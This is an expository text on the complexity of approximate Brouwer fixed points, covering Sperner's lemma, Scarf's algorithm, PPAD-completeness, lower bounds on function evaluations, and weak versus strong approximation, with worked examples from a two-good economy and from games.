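A program can check a proposed answer y without knowing x* by computing F(y), subtracting y and comparing the size of the result with ε. Fractions with very long numerators and denominators can pass this test, so the formal problem sets a polynomial limit on the length of answers. The rounding argument shows that at least one valid answer fits within this limit.

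### Approximate equilibrium prices for economy B

The only equilibrium price ratio in economy B is √2. Scaled to add up to 1, the equilibrium prices are 2 − √2 and √2 − 1, or about 0.586 and 0.414. At a price ratio r, the excess demand for good 1 is

z_1 = 3/(r + 1) + 12/(r + 2) − 21/(r + 3),

and Walras's law gives z_2 = −r · z_1. With these two formulas, a program can evaluate the price map from the introduction exactly at any positive rational prices.

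At prices (3/5, 2/5), the price ratio is 3/2 and z_1 = 6/5 + 24/7 − 14/3 = −4/105. Good 2 therefore has an excess demand of 2/35. The map raises the price of good 2 from 2/5 to 16/35 and then divides both prices by 37/35, which gives (21/37, 16/37). Each price moves by 6/185. The same calculation at two other price lists gives smaller movements.

| Prices | Excess demand for good 1 | Prices after applying the map | Movement |
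|---|---|---|---|
| (3/5, 2/5) | −4/105 | (21/37, 16/37) | 6/185 ≈ 0.032 |
| (7/12, 5/12) | 5/748 | (1324/2259, 935/2259) | 25/9036 ≈ 0.0028 |
| (17/29, 12/29) | −72/63017 | (36941/63119, 26178/63119) | 1734/1830451 ≈ 0.00095 |

For ε = 1/100, the prices (7/12, 5/12) are acceptable and (3/5, 2/5) are not. For ε = 1/1000, only (17/29, 12/29) is acceptable among these three pairs. Each check is exact and uses only fractions, although the equilibrium prices are irrational.

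We can use the rounding argument to work out in advance how many digits are enough. The price map of economy B has a Lipschitz constant below 2, so for ε = 1/100 a grid spacing below 1/300 is enough, and nine binary digits provide it. Rounding 2 − √2 down to nine binary digits gives 299/512, and the map moves the prices (299/512, 213/512) by about 0.002.

The choice of map also affects which prices are acceptable. Etessami and Yannakakis note that different functions can have the same fixed points but different approximate ones. Suppose a second map moves every price list in the same direction as the first, but only a tenth as far. This map also has the equilibrium of economy B as its only fixed point, but it moves (3/5, 2/5) by 6/1850, or about 0.003. These prices are now acceptable for ε = 1/100, although the traders' excess demands have not changed.

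### Maps with values that are too long

To check an answer quickly, a program must evaluate F quickly. Etessami and Yannakakis call a family of maps polynomially computable if it meets two requirements. First, the domain of each map is a bounded region with flat sides, and a program can compute a rational description of it in polynomial time. Second, for every rational point x in the domain, F(x) is rational, and a program can compute it in time polynomial in the size of x and of the map's description.

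Repeated squaring can violate the second requirement. For example, k squarings compute x^(2^k) on [0,1], whose value at x = 1/2 has a denominator of more than 2^k bits. The function is not especially steep, since its Lipschitz constant, 2^k, takes only k + 1 bits to write.

Research on these problems often describes functions by arithmetic circuits, which are lists of operations such as addition, multiplication, maximum and comparison, each applied to inputs, constants or earlier results. Fearnley and colleagues point out that earlier work seems to have overlooked that repeated squaring can make the intermediate numbers in such circuits very long. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, who also noticed the problem, proposed that the input include a limit on the length of these numbers, and that any point where the circuit exceeds the limit count as an answer.

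Fearnley and colleagues instead restrict the circuits. In a circuit of size s, any chain of operations leading to an output may contain at most log2 s multiplications of two computed quantities. Each of these at most roughly doubles the number of bits, so together they increase it by a factor of at most about s. The circuit may multiply by constants in its description without limit, because each such multiplication adds only as many bits as the constant has. A program can quickly check that a circuit follows this rule, and can then evaluate it in polynomial time at any rational point.

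If the input describes F by a Turing machine instead of a circuit, the problem also has to limit the machine's running time. Checking an answer requires running the machine, which could otherwise take too long or never halt.

### Maps that are too steep

A map can be easy to evaluate and still have no short approximate fixed points. Let M = 2^(2^k), and define F on [0,1] by F(x) = min(1, max(0, M(1/3 − x))). F falls from 1 to 0 over the interval [1/3 − 1/M, 1/3]. It moves points to the left of this interval by at least 2/3, and points from 1/3 upwards by at least 1/3. For ε = 1/3, every acceptable answer therefore lies strictly inside the interval.

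Any fraction a/b other than 1/3 differs from 1/3 by at least 1/(3b), so an answer must have a denominator above M/3, which takes about 2^k bits to write. F is still easy to evaluate. If the denominator of x is at most M/3, a program only has to check whether x is below 1/3. If the denominator is larger, x is already so long that the program can write out M and calculate F(x) directly.

Etessami and Yannakakis exclude such cases by requiring F to be *polynomially continuous*. For every rational ε > 0, there must be a rational δ > 0 such that any two points less than δ apart have values less than ε apart. The number of bits needed to write δ must be at most a fixed polynomial in the number of bits needed to write ε and the description of F. A computable modulus of continuity, which Baigger's map has, is not enough, because the number of bits it requires for δ can grow faster than any polynomial.

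A map can meet this condition even if its Lipschitz constant L is very large. The rounding argument needs only about log2((L + 1)/ε) digits, so L = 2^1000 adds about a thousand digits to each coordinate. In the example with M, however, L is 2^(2^k), so log2 L is 2^k, which is exponential in k.

### Inputs that give a false Lipschitz constant

An input usually contains a circuit for F and a claimed Lipschitz constant L, but L may be wrong. The comparison operation even lets the circuit describe a function with jumps. Fearnley and colleagues note that no known rule for writing circuits guarantees a given Lipschitz constant while allowing all these operations.

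The function from the introduction, which sends everything below 1/2 to 1 and everything else to 0, moves every point by at least 1/2, so it has no approximate fixed point for ε = 1/2. If an input describes this function and gives L = 10, that input has no answer under the definition so far, so the problem fails the existence condition.

The usual solution is to count a proof that L is wrong as a valid answer. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou introduced this approach in 2011 for a related problem. The proof is a pair of points x and y with |F(x) − F(y)| > L|x − y|. For the function with the jump and L = 10, the points 0.49 and 0.5 are such a pair, because their values differ by 1 when the difference should be at most 0.1. Checking a pair takes two evaluations of F.

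Every input now has a short answer. On a grid fine enough for the rounding argument, either some grid point is an approximate fixed point of F, or two grid points violate the Lipschitz bound and so prove that L is wrong. To see why, suppose that no two grid points violate the bound. Then some function G on the whole cube has Lipschitz constant L and agrees with F at every grid point. For example, the i-th coordinate of G(x) can be the minimum of F_i(y) + L|x − y| over all grid points y, capped at 1. By Brouwer's theorem G has a fixed point, so by the rounding argument G moves some grid point by less than ε, and F moves that grid point by the same amount.

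A circuit may also send points outside the cube. Replacing every output coordinate below 0 with 0 and every one above 1 with 1 prevents this without increasing the Lipschitz constant. For other regions with flat sides, Fearnley and colleagues move each output to the nearest point of the region.

Another option is to consider only inputs with a correct L, which makes this a promise problem. It is not formally in TFNP because nobody knows how to check efficiently whether an input satisfies the promise. For finding Brouwer fixed points, the two versions are about equally hard, because the inputs used to prove hardness already satisfy the promise.

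These inputs use *linear* arithmetic circuits, which do not compare quantities or multiply two computed ones. The function such a circuit computes has no jumps, and the circuit's size s limits how steep the function can be. Adding two quantities at most doubles the larger of their Lipschitz constants, and multiplying a quantity by a constant of at most s bits multiplies its Lipschitz constant by at most 2^s. Since any path through the circuit has at most s operations, the function's Lipschitz constant is at most 2^(s²). *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* (2022) also suggests using linear circuits to guarantee a bound.

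Fearnley and colleagues also show how to replace a circuit that follows their multiplication rule with a linear circuit that approximates it to any chosen accuracy. If the approximation fails at some point, a program can use that point to find two points that violate the supposed Lipschitz constant.

### Tolerances in binary, in unary and as constants

If the input gives ε in binary, a polynomial-time algorithm may only take time polynomial in the number of bits of ε. If the input gives 1/ε in unary, as a row of 1/ε marks, the algorithm may take time polynomial in 1/ε. If ε is a constant, such as 1/88, it is not part of the input, and the algorithm only has to work for that value.

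Trying every grid point in d dimensions means checking about ((L + 1)/ε)^d points. With d = 2, L = 10 and ε = 1/1000, this is about 121 million points. Halving ε adds one bit to a binary input but roughly quadruples the number of points. With d and L fixed, this method therefore takes polynomial time if ε is constant or in unary, but exponential time if ε is in binary.

In one dimension, a tolerance written in binary causes no difficulty. Fearnley and colleagues explain that binary search quickly finds neighbouring grid points x and y, with x < y, F(x) ≥ x and F(y) ≤ y. If h is the distance between them, F moves the two points by a total of F(x) − F(y) + h. This is at most (L + 1)h unless the pair violates the claimed Lipschitz constant L. So on a fine enough grid, either at least one of the points is an approximate fixed point or the pair proves that L is wrong.

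Weak approximation with a tolerance written in binary is PPAD-complete in two or more dimensions, meaning that it belongs to the path-following class PPAD and that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* credits Papadimitriou with the proof for three dimensions and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng with the extension to two.

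The problem stays hard with a unary tolerance if the number of dimensions d can grow. It remains PPAD-complete when 1/ε and L are only polynomial in d, according to *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points*. *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014) proves that weak approximation is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, even for the constants L = 80 and ε = 1/88. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) builds on a later proof of hardness with constant L and ε. When L and ε are constant, the grid's spacing is also constant, but the number of grid points still grows exponentially with d.

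An approximate fixed point is easier to find when F is one step of gradient descent, a method that minimises a function by repeatedly moving downhill. Fearnley and colleagues show that if ε and L are in unary, finding one on the unit cube takes polynomial time in any number of dimensions. Each step that moves the point by at least ε lowers the function by some minimum amount, and the function can fall only by a limited amount, so the method soon reaches a point that the next step moves by less than ε. With binary inputs, the problem is probably hard even on a square.

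The encoding of L also matters. *Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (2020) proves that weak approximation on a square is PPAD-hard for every constant ε below 1/2 if L can be exponentially large. This result cannot extend to ε above 1/2, because the function never moves the centre of the square by more than 1/2. The hardness proofs for two and three dimensions with a bounded L use an exponentially small ε instead. Either choice makes (L + 1)/ε, and therefore the number of grid points, exponentially large.

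## Finding an approximate fixed point by labelling and path-following

A program that checks grid points one by one can use each evaluation of F to determine which coordinates F raises and which it lowers, as well as whether F moves the point by less than ε. Suppose the program labels each grid point with a coordinate that F does not raise. If points carrying all the different labels lie close together and F is not too steep, F can hardly move those points. Sperner's lemma, which the German mathematician Emanuel Sperner published in 1928, guarantees that such points exist, and its proof describes a walk that leads to them.

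### Sperner's lemma

Suppose we divide a large triangle into small triangles, called cells, so that neighbouring cells share a whole edge, and label every vertex 1, 2 or 3. The three corners of the large triangle get different labels, and a vertex on one of its sides gets the label of one of that side's two endpoints. Interior vertices may have any label. By Sperner's lemma, the number of cells with all three labels is odd, so there is at least one.

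To prove it, we can treat the cells as rooms and every edge between a 1 and a 2 as a door. A room with the labels 1, 2 and 3 has one door, a room with the labels 1, 1, 2 or 1, 2, 2 has two, and every other room has none. Doors to the outside can only be on the side between corners 1 and 2, because each of the other sides lacks one of these labels. The labels along that side start at 1 and end at 2, so they change an odd number of times. Each change is a door, so the number of outside doors is odd.

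A walk enters through an outside door and leaves each room by its second door, if there is one. It never returns to a room, since that would take a third door. There are finitely many rooms, so the walk ends either back outside or in a room with only one door, which has all three labels. Each walk that ends outside uses two outside doors. The number of outside doors is odd, so an odd number of walks, and therefore at least one, end in a room with all three labels. Other walks join any remaining rooms of this kind in pairs, so the total number of such rooms is odd.

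Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument*, prevents walks from leading back outside by drawing lines from corner 1 to every vertex on the side with the doors, which adds a strip of long, thin triangles along that side. The line from corner 1 to corner 2 is then the only outside door, so a walk that starts there must end at a fully labelled triangle. In a tetrahedron with four labels, the doors are triangles with the labels 1, 2 and 3, and the walk enters through a fully labelled triangle on the outer face. The same step extends the method from each dimension to the next.

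### From a map to labels

Let F be a Brouwer map on the simplex of lists of n nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. Etessami (2008), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Fixed Points of Algebraic Functions*, gives a point x the label i if x_i > 0 and F_i(x) ≤ x_i. Such an i always exists, because if F raised every positive coordinate, the new coordinates would add up to more than 1. If several labels are possible, we take the smallest.

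These labels obey Sperner's rules. At corner i only the i-th coordinate is positive, so the label must be i. On the side where x_3 = 0, no point can have label 3. For the price map from the introduction, any good with a positive price and no excess demand can be the label.

Suppose that a cell has all n labels, that F has Lipschitz constant L, and that no coordinate varies by more than h within the cell. Let x be any point of the cell. For each i, some corner y of the cell has the label i, so F_i(y) ≤ y_i and

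F_i(x) − x_i ≤ (F_i(x) − F_i(y)) + (y_i − x_i) ≤ (L + 1)h.

F therefore raises no coordinate of x by more than (L + 1)h. Since the changes add up to zero, one coordinate can fall only as far as the other n − 1 rise in total, which is at most (n − 1)(L + 1)h. Every point of the cell is thus a weak ε-approximate fixed point if

h < ε / ((n − 1)(L + 1)).

With three goods, L = 10 and ε = 1/1000, h must be below 1/22,000. A looser bound of 1/11,000 was enough for rounding an exact fixed point, but that argument assumes we already know the fixed point. For maps without a Lipschitz constant, Etessami requires h to be at most ε/2n and small enough that the values of F at any two points of a cell differ by less than ε/2n.

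### Economy B on a grid of tenths

With two goods, the simplex is a line segment and the cells are intervals. If q is the price of good 2 in economy B, the prices are (1 − q, q). At q = 0.4, the price map sends (0.6, 0.4) to about (0.568, 0.432). It lowers the price of good 1, so the label is 1. At q = 0.5, good 1 has an excess demand of 1/4 and good 2 an excess supply of 1/4. The map sends (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), so the label is 2.

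The grid points from 0 to 0.4 have label 1, and those from 0.5 to 1 have label 2. The only cell with both labels is the interval from 0.4 to 0.5, which contains the equilibrium price √2 − 1, or about 0.414. On a grid of hundredths, the labels change between 0.41 and 0.42. The map has a Lipschitz constant below 2, so it moves every point in this smaller cell by less than 0.03.

### A walk through a triangle

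As a two-dimensional example, let F(x, y, z) = (y, z, x). This map rotates the triangle by a third of a turn, and its only fixed point is the centre, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Dividing each side into four parts gives 15 vertices and 16 cells. A vertex gets label 1 if x > 0 and x ≥ y. Otherwise, it gets label 2 if y ≥ z and label 3 if y < z.

Draw the triangle with corner 1 at the bottom left, corner 2 at the bottom right and corner 3 at the top. From top to bottom, the rows of labels are

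- 3
- 1 3
- 1 1 2
- 1 1 2 2
- 1 1 1 2 2

The bottom side has one door, between its third and fourth vertices. The walk from there passes through five cells. The table gives their corners in units of 1/4, so (2, 2, 0) stands for (1/2, 1/2, 0).

| Cell | Corners | Labels | Next door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2, 0), (1, 3, 0), (1, 2, 1) | 1, 2, 2 | (2, 2, 0) to (1, 2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 2, 0), (1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1) | 1, 2, 1 | (1, 2, 1) to (2, 1, 1) |
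| 3 | (1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2) | 2, 1, 1 | (1, 2, 1) to (1, 1, 2) |
| 4 | (1, 2, 1), (1, 1, 2), (0, 2, 2) | 2, 1, 2 | (1, 1, 2) to (0, 2, 2) |
| 5 | (1, 1, 2), (0, 2, 2), (0, 1, 3) | 1, 2, 3 | none |

The exact fixed point is at the centre of cell 3, but the walk passes through that cell because none of its corners has the label 3. It stops in cell 5, where F moves the corners by 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The grid is too coarse to give a useful answer. With L = 1 and h = 1/4, the bound on the movement is 1, and no map of the triangle can move a point further than that.

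When each side is divided into 40 parts, the only cell with all three labels has corners (13, 13, 14)/40, (12, 14, 14)/40 and (12, 13, 15)/40. F moves these corners by 1/40, 2/40 and 3/40 respectively, so any of them is acceptable for ε = 1/10.

### Scarf's algorithm

The economist Herbert Scarf turned this kind of walk into a method for computing equilibria. Scarf (1966) presented it in a discussion paper, *The Approximation of Fixed Points of a Continuous Mapping*, and the journal version followed in 1967. According to *A Refinement Procedure for Computing Fixed Points Using Scarf's Primitive Sets*, the original method searches through a sequence of combinatorial objects called primitive sets. It does not divide the simplex into triangles, but Ivanov (2019), in *Beyond Sperner's lemma*, notes that its outline resembles the proof from Sperner's lemma. Harold Kuhn and others later refined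 the algorithm, and the version with cells and doors is now the usual way to explain it.

The program stores only the current cell and the door through which it entered, not the whole grid. To leave through a door with ends a and b, it replaces the third corner c with the vertex on the other side of the door, which in the triangular grid is a + b − c. When the walk leaves cell 1 in the example, this gives (2, 2, 0) + (1, 2, 1) − (1, 3, 0) = (2, 1, 1). The program then evaluates F once to find the new vertex's label. If the label is 3, the walk ends. If it is 1 or 2, the next door runs from the new vertex to whichever end of the old door has the other label.

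Each step is fast if F meets the conditions from the previous section and the program can quickly find the starting cell and the neighbours of any cell, but Etessami points out that this does not limit the number of steps. A triangle with N parts per side has N² cells, so with N = 2^20 it has about a trillion, and the walk may pass through a large share of them.

### Where Brouwer's theorem needs more

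Papadimitriou's proof of Brouwer's theorem obtains a sequence of nearly fixed points from Sperner's lemma. Each x_k is the centre of a fully labelled cell in the k-th of ever finer grids, and the limit of a convergent subsequence is a fixed point. Scarf's algorithm can compute each x_k, but it does not select the subsequence.

A map with two goods shows why this matters. Let F send (t, 1 − t) to the point whose first coordinate is

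t + (t − 1/3)²(3/4 − t).

The fixed points are t = 1/3 and t = 3/4. F lowers t above 3/4 and raises it everywhere else except at the fixed points. A grid point therefore has label 1 if t is exactly 1/3 or at least 3/4, and label 2 otherwise. If we start at t = 0 and stop at the first change of label, we stop next to 1/3 when the number of parts N is a multiple of 3, and next to 3/4 when it is not. The centres for N = 10, 11, 12, … therefore keep switching between values near 1/3 and values near 3/4, and do not converge.

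In this example, leaving out the multiples of 3 gives a convergent sequence. Baigger's map shows that no program can choose a convergent subsequence for every computable map and also bound the error.

### The class PPAD

The walk has a direction. In the example, it always crosses a door with the label 1 on its left, so a program can compute from any cell on the path which door leads forwards and which leads back, without knowing the earlier steps. Papadimitriou used this property to define a class of search problems in which a program describes the path, and the path need not run through triangles.

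The input to the basic problem, called End-of-Line, is a successor program S and a predecessor program P, which each turn an m-bit string into an m-bit string. Both are Boolean circuits, so they always finish quickly. There is an arrow from u to a different string v if S(u) = v and P(v) = u. Each string has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the strings form separate paths, loops and isolated points. The string of all zeros has an arrow out but none in, so it is a known end of a path. The task is to find any other end of a path.

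With m = 3, the arrows might be 000 → 101 → 011 and 110 → 010, with the other strings isolated. The acceptable answers are 011, 110 and 010. With m = 100, S and P can still be short programs, but a path may contain up to 2^100 strings. An answer always exists because a path that starts at one end must stop somewhere. A program can check a proposed answer by running S and P a few times.

PPAD ("polynomial parity argument in a directed graph") consists of the search problems reducible to End-of-Line in polynomial time. The definition accepts the end of any path because requiring the far end of the path that starts at the all-zeros string would make the problem much more general. Papadimitriou proved that this version would be as hard as any search problem that a machine can solve with polynomial memory and no time limit. In the proof, the strings are the successive states of a reversible computation,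 and the far end is its final state.

### Why approximate Brouwer is complete for PPAD

Weak approximation is in PPAD because Scarf's walk is the kind of path that PPAD requires. Each string encodes a cell. S and P evaluate F at the cell's corners to find the next and previous cells, respectively. Every path endpoint other than the starting one is a fully labelled cell. If the Lipschitz constant L in the input is correct, every corner of that cell is an acceptable answer. If F moves a corner by ε or more, two of the cell's corners violate the bound L, and that pair is also an acceptable answer under the definition in the previous section.

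To show that the problem is complete for PPAD, Papadimitriou turned an arbitrary End-of-Line problem into a labelled cube. The labels run from 0 to 3 and follow rules on the cube's faces that correspond to Sperner's. Nearly all grid points have the label 0. Each path in the End-of-Line problem becomes a thin tube through the cube. Inside the tube, the labels 1, 2 and 3 fill three sectors that meet along its core. The wall of the tube separates the core from the label 0 outside, so all four labels meet only where a tube ends.

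Short tubes for the strings lie near one edge of the cube, and short tubes for the arrows lie near another. These edges are perpendicular and do not meet, so the straight tubes that connect the short tubes never come close to each other. A program can compute the label of any grid point from its coordinates and a few runs of S and P. The small cubes with all four labels are exactly at the ends of paths other than the known start, so finding one solves the End-of-Line problem.

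The labelling then defines a map with a step s no larger than the grid spacing. The map raises every coordinate of a grid point labelled 0 by s, and lowers the corresponding coordinate of a grid point labelled 1, 2 or 3 by s. Each point inside a tetrahedral cell moves by a weighted average of the movements of the cell's corners. If no corner is labelled 0, the weights of labels 1, 2 and 3 add up to 1, so at least one coordinate falls by s/3 or more. If one of the other labels is missing, a similar calculation gives a movement of at least s/5. With ε = s/5, every weak ε-approximate fixed point therefore lies in a cell with all four labels.

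In a plane, the tubes would have to cross. To avoid this, the two paths can swap continuations where they meet. This changes which ends belong together but creates no new ends, and any end is a valid answer to End-of-Line. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) dates Chen and Deng's result for two dimensions to 2009. The result also covers finding a three-label cell in a triangle. Chen and Deng also proved that finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for approximate fixed points would therefore also solve two-player games.

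### The number of function evaluations

In the plane, repeatedly cutting the triangle can find a fully labelled cell faster than following the path. By the doors-and-rooms argument, any region made of cells contains an odd number of fully labelled cells exactly when its boundary has an odd number of doors. A program can therefore cut the triangle along a grid line, label the points on the cut, keep a part with an odd number of doors on its boundary, and repeat. The cuts get shorter as the region shrinks, so the number of evaluations is proportional to N, even when the path would pass through a large share of the N² cells.

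However, each extra binary digit of accuracy doubles N. In *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fix points*, Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis (1989) proved that this kind of growth is unavoidable for algorithms that treat F as a black box, which can evaluate F at points of their choice but cannot look at the program that computes it. In the worst case, the number of evaluations grows exponentially with both the number of digits of accuracy and the number of dimensions. For a fixed number of dimensions d, where d is at least 2, it grows like (L/ε)^(d−1). An algorithm that has evaluated F at only a few points cannot distinguish F from another map that agrees with it at those points but has its fixed points elsewhere.

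An earlier conference version, *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points*, states in its abstract that the result covers all general-purpose fixed-point algorithms, including Scarf's. A worst-case lower bound does not contradict Scarf's conjecture that his algorithm typically takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of variables.

The bound also leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for PPAD, where the input contains the circuit for F. An algorithm could analyse the circuit and find a fixed point without following the path, although Papadimitriou remarked that all the algorithms proposed by then treated F as a black box.

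### Polynomial-time algorithms for PPAD in late 2026

As of late 2026, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem or proved that none exists. A proof that none exists would show that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a machine could quickly find any short answer that it can quickly check. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) describes P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

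The evidence that PPAD is hard comes mainly from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. The usual approach encodes a long computation as a path and attaches a proof to each point on the path that the computation has reached that stage. The end of the path contains the result, and there is no fast way to find it if the cryptographic assumptions hold. In 2015, Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen carried out this approach using program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but hides how it works.

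Later proofs rely on more familiar assumptions. One is that Learning with Errors, the problem of solving systems of linear equations with small random errors, is hard even for algorithms that take somewhat more than polynomial time. A 2026 result by Choudhuri assumes that another lattice problem is hard, that of finding a short whole-number solution to linear equations. A polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD would refute each of these assumptions.

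*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) constructs PPAD problems that a solver making polynomially many queries has only a negligible chance of solving. The proof needs no unproven assumption, but it applies to a model where everyone can query the same random function. The result is strong evidence within that model, but Fleming and colleagues note that black-box hardness does not in general carry over to problems where the solver can read the whole program.

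Some results assume more than that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) states the hypothesis that End-of-Line with an input of M bits takes time exponential in M, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This hypothesis was modelled on the exponential-time hypothesis for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. OpenAI refuted the 3-SAT hypothesis in October 2026. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm lowers the exponent for a formula with n variables from a multiple of n to roughly n · log log n / √(log n). A similar speed-up for End-of-Line would not refute the hypothesis about it, which already allows for savings of that size.

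## Nearly fixed points and points near a fixed point

Scarf's walk ends at a point that the map hardly moves, but that point may be far from every exact fixed point. Etessami and Yannakakis compare this to a physical system that is only slightly off balance but far from its equilibrium. They therefore distinguish weak approximation from *strong approximation*, which takes the same input but must output a rational point within distance ε of some x* with F(x*) = x*. Distance again means the largest difference in any coordinate.

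In economy B the two criteria agree well. The price map moves the prices (17/29, 12/29) by less than 0.001, and these prices are within 0.0005 of the equilibrium. More prices count as weak approximations under the slower map from the earlier example, but that map has the same fixed point, so the strong approximations are unchanged.

Strong approximations are harder to check. A program must prove that an exact fixed point lies within ε of y, and evaluating F at y is not enough to prove this.

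### Close points move little

If F is polynomially continuous, every point close enough to a fixed point x* is also a weak approximation. The rounding argument already showed this for Lipschitz maps. Given ε, choose δ so that any two points less than δ apart have values less than ε/2 apart. If y is closer to x* than both δ and ε/2, then F(y) and y are each less than ε/2 from x*, so F moves y by less than ε. Since δ needs only polynomially many bits, an algorithm for strong approximation also solves weak approximation when run with a smaller tolerance.

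A nearly fixed point can be far from every fixed point, even in one dimension. For a small positive number c, let F(x) = (1 − c)x + c on the interval from 0 to 1. F moves x by c(1 − x), so its only fixed point is 1. If c is 1/1000, F moves the point 0 by only 1/1000, although 0 is as far from the fixed point as the interval allows.

A smaller tolerance solves the problem here. If F moves x by less than c/100, then x is within 1/100 of the fixed point. The number c is part of the input, so writing down c/100 takes only a few more bits. This remedy becomes impractical if repeated squaring lets a short description of F produce a c with a huge number of digits.

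### The squaring example

Consider a map of the cube [0,1]^(k+1) with coordinates y_1, ..., y_k and x. It sends

- y_1 to 1/2,
- y_i to (y_{i−1})² for i = 2, ..., k,
- x to (1 − y_k)x + y_k.

The first k coordinates follow the repeated-squaring map described earlier, so at a fixed point they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, ending with y_k = 2^-(2^(k−1)). The last coordinate, x, must satisfy y_k(1 − x) = 0. Since y_k is positive, x = 1, and the map has only one fixed point.

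Suppose y_1 to y_{k−1} keep these values, but y_k and x are both 0. For k = 3 this is the point (1/2, 1/4, 0, 0), which the map sends to (1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 0). The map changes only y_k, by 2^-(2^(k−1)). It leaves x at 0 because it moves x towards 1 only in proportion to y_k, which is 0. Yet the point is at distance 1 from the fixed point, because x is 0 instead of 1.

The movement is 2^-32 (about 2 · 10^-10) for k = 6 and 2^-512 (about 7 · 10^-155) for k = 10. For k = 12, a program using standard double-precision arithmetic would round the movement to zero and report an exact fixed point.

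This map meets all the earlier conditions for a well-posed problem. Its description grows only in proportion to k, its Lipschitz constant is 2, and one evaluation squares each number at most once, so the values stay short. Weak approximation is therefore a reasonable task for this map, but its answers may give no information about x. Excluding the bad point for k = 10 requires a tolerance of at most 2^-512, which takes over 500 bits to write. Each additional coordinate doubles this length.

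Strong approximation is easy in this example, since the fixed point x = 1 follows directly from the formula. It is hard only for a program that tries to get close to that point by making the movement small.

### Three-player and two-player games

The same gap occurs in games. Nash used a map much like the price map to prove that equilibria exist. The map raises the probability of each action that would give a player a higher payoff than their current strategy, in proportion to the gain, and then rescales the probabilities. Its fixed points are the Nash equilibria. An ε-equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain more than ε by switching. If each player has at most n actions, Nash's map moves an ε-equilibrium by at most (n + 1)ε. Etessami and Yannakakis also prove a bound in the other direction, so finding an ε-equilibrium is equivalent, up to polynomial-time work,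 to weak approximation for Nash's map.

They construct games with a single equilibrium and an ε-equilibrium that is almost as far from it as possible, even though ε is doubly exponentially small. The four-player version is easier to follow. Let t = 2^-(2^m), the result of starting with 1/2 and squaring m times. The construction makes equilibrium probabilities reproduce the steps of a calculation, so that in the equilibrium player 1 chooses two particular actions with probabilities t/K and 2t/K, where K > 1. Player 4 guesses which of these two actions player 1 will choose, and gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise.

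Player 4 should always guess the second action, which is twice as likely. Always guessing the first would lower player 4's expected payoff by only t/K, because player 1 rarely chooses either action. The other players' payoffs do not depend on player 4, so the result is still a t-equilibrium. But player 4 now guesses the first action with probability 1 instead of 0, so this t-equilibrium is at distance 1 from the only equilibrium. The game's size is polynomial in m, whereas t has about 2^m binary digits.

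With three players, the third does the guessing but must also play the rest of the game with a tiny probability. The distance is then 1 − 2^-q, where q is polynomial in the size of the game. Using more digits might still be feasible for k = 10 or k = 12 in the squaring map, but in general even a tolerance with exponentially many bits may not guarantee a point near an equilibrium.

Even in games with extra structure, an approximate equilibrium can be far from every exact one. In a potential game, a single function gives how much any player gains by switching actions. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) studies such games after a perturbation that makes players use every action with some small probability ε. For every n, it constructs a three-player potential game whose perturbed version can have an exact equilibrium far from every equilibrium of the original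 game. The distance is at least proportional to 1/n, and this holds for all ε between 2^-(2^n) and 1/(4n).

Etessami and Yannakakis prove that for every two-player game and every distance δ, there is an ε with polynomially many bits such that every ε-equilibrium is within δ of an exact equilibrium. Their proof first shows that in any ε-equilibrium, an action that a player uses with probability above √ε must have a payoff within √ε of the best action's. Otherwise, the player could gain more than ε by moving that probability to the best action.

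The next step is to find strategies within δ of the given ones that come closest to an exact equilibrium. Let z bound both the probabilities of the rarely used actions and the amounts by which the other actions fall short of the best. All the conditions are linear, as they are for exact equilibria of two-player games. The smallest possible z is therefore the solution of a linear program and has polynomially many bits, so it is either zero or not extremely small.

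The minimum value of z is at most √ε because of the original ε-equilibrium. If √ε is smaller than every positive value the minimum could take, the minimum must be zero. An exact equilibrium then exists within δ of the original, and solving the linear program finds it. With three players, the conditions are no longer linear, and the argument fails because the smallest positive value can be as small as t.

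### How Scarf and Anderson can both be right

Etessami and Yannakakis discuss two older statements that seem to contradict each other. Scarf remarked in his original paper that, for general maps, there is no constructive way to get from nearly fixed points to points near a fixed point. Anderson (1986), in *"Almost" implies "near"*, proved a general principle that any object that almost satisfies a property is near one that satisfies it exactly, with Brouwer fixed points as one example. In that case, the principle means that for every Brouwer map F and every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every point F moves by less than δ is within ε of a fixed point.

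A short proof uses the set of points at distance at least ε from every fixed point. If this set is empty, any positive δ will do. Otherwise, |F(x) − x| has a positive minimum on the set, because the set is closed and bounded and the function is continuous and never zero there. We can take that minimum as δ.

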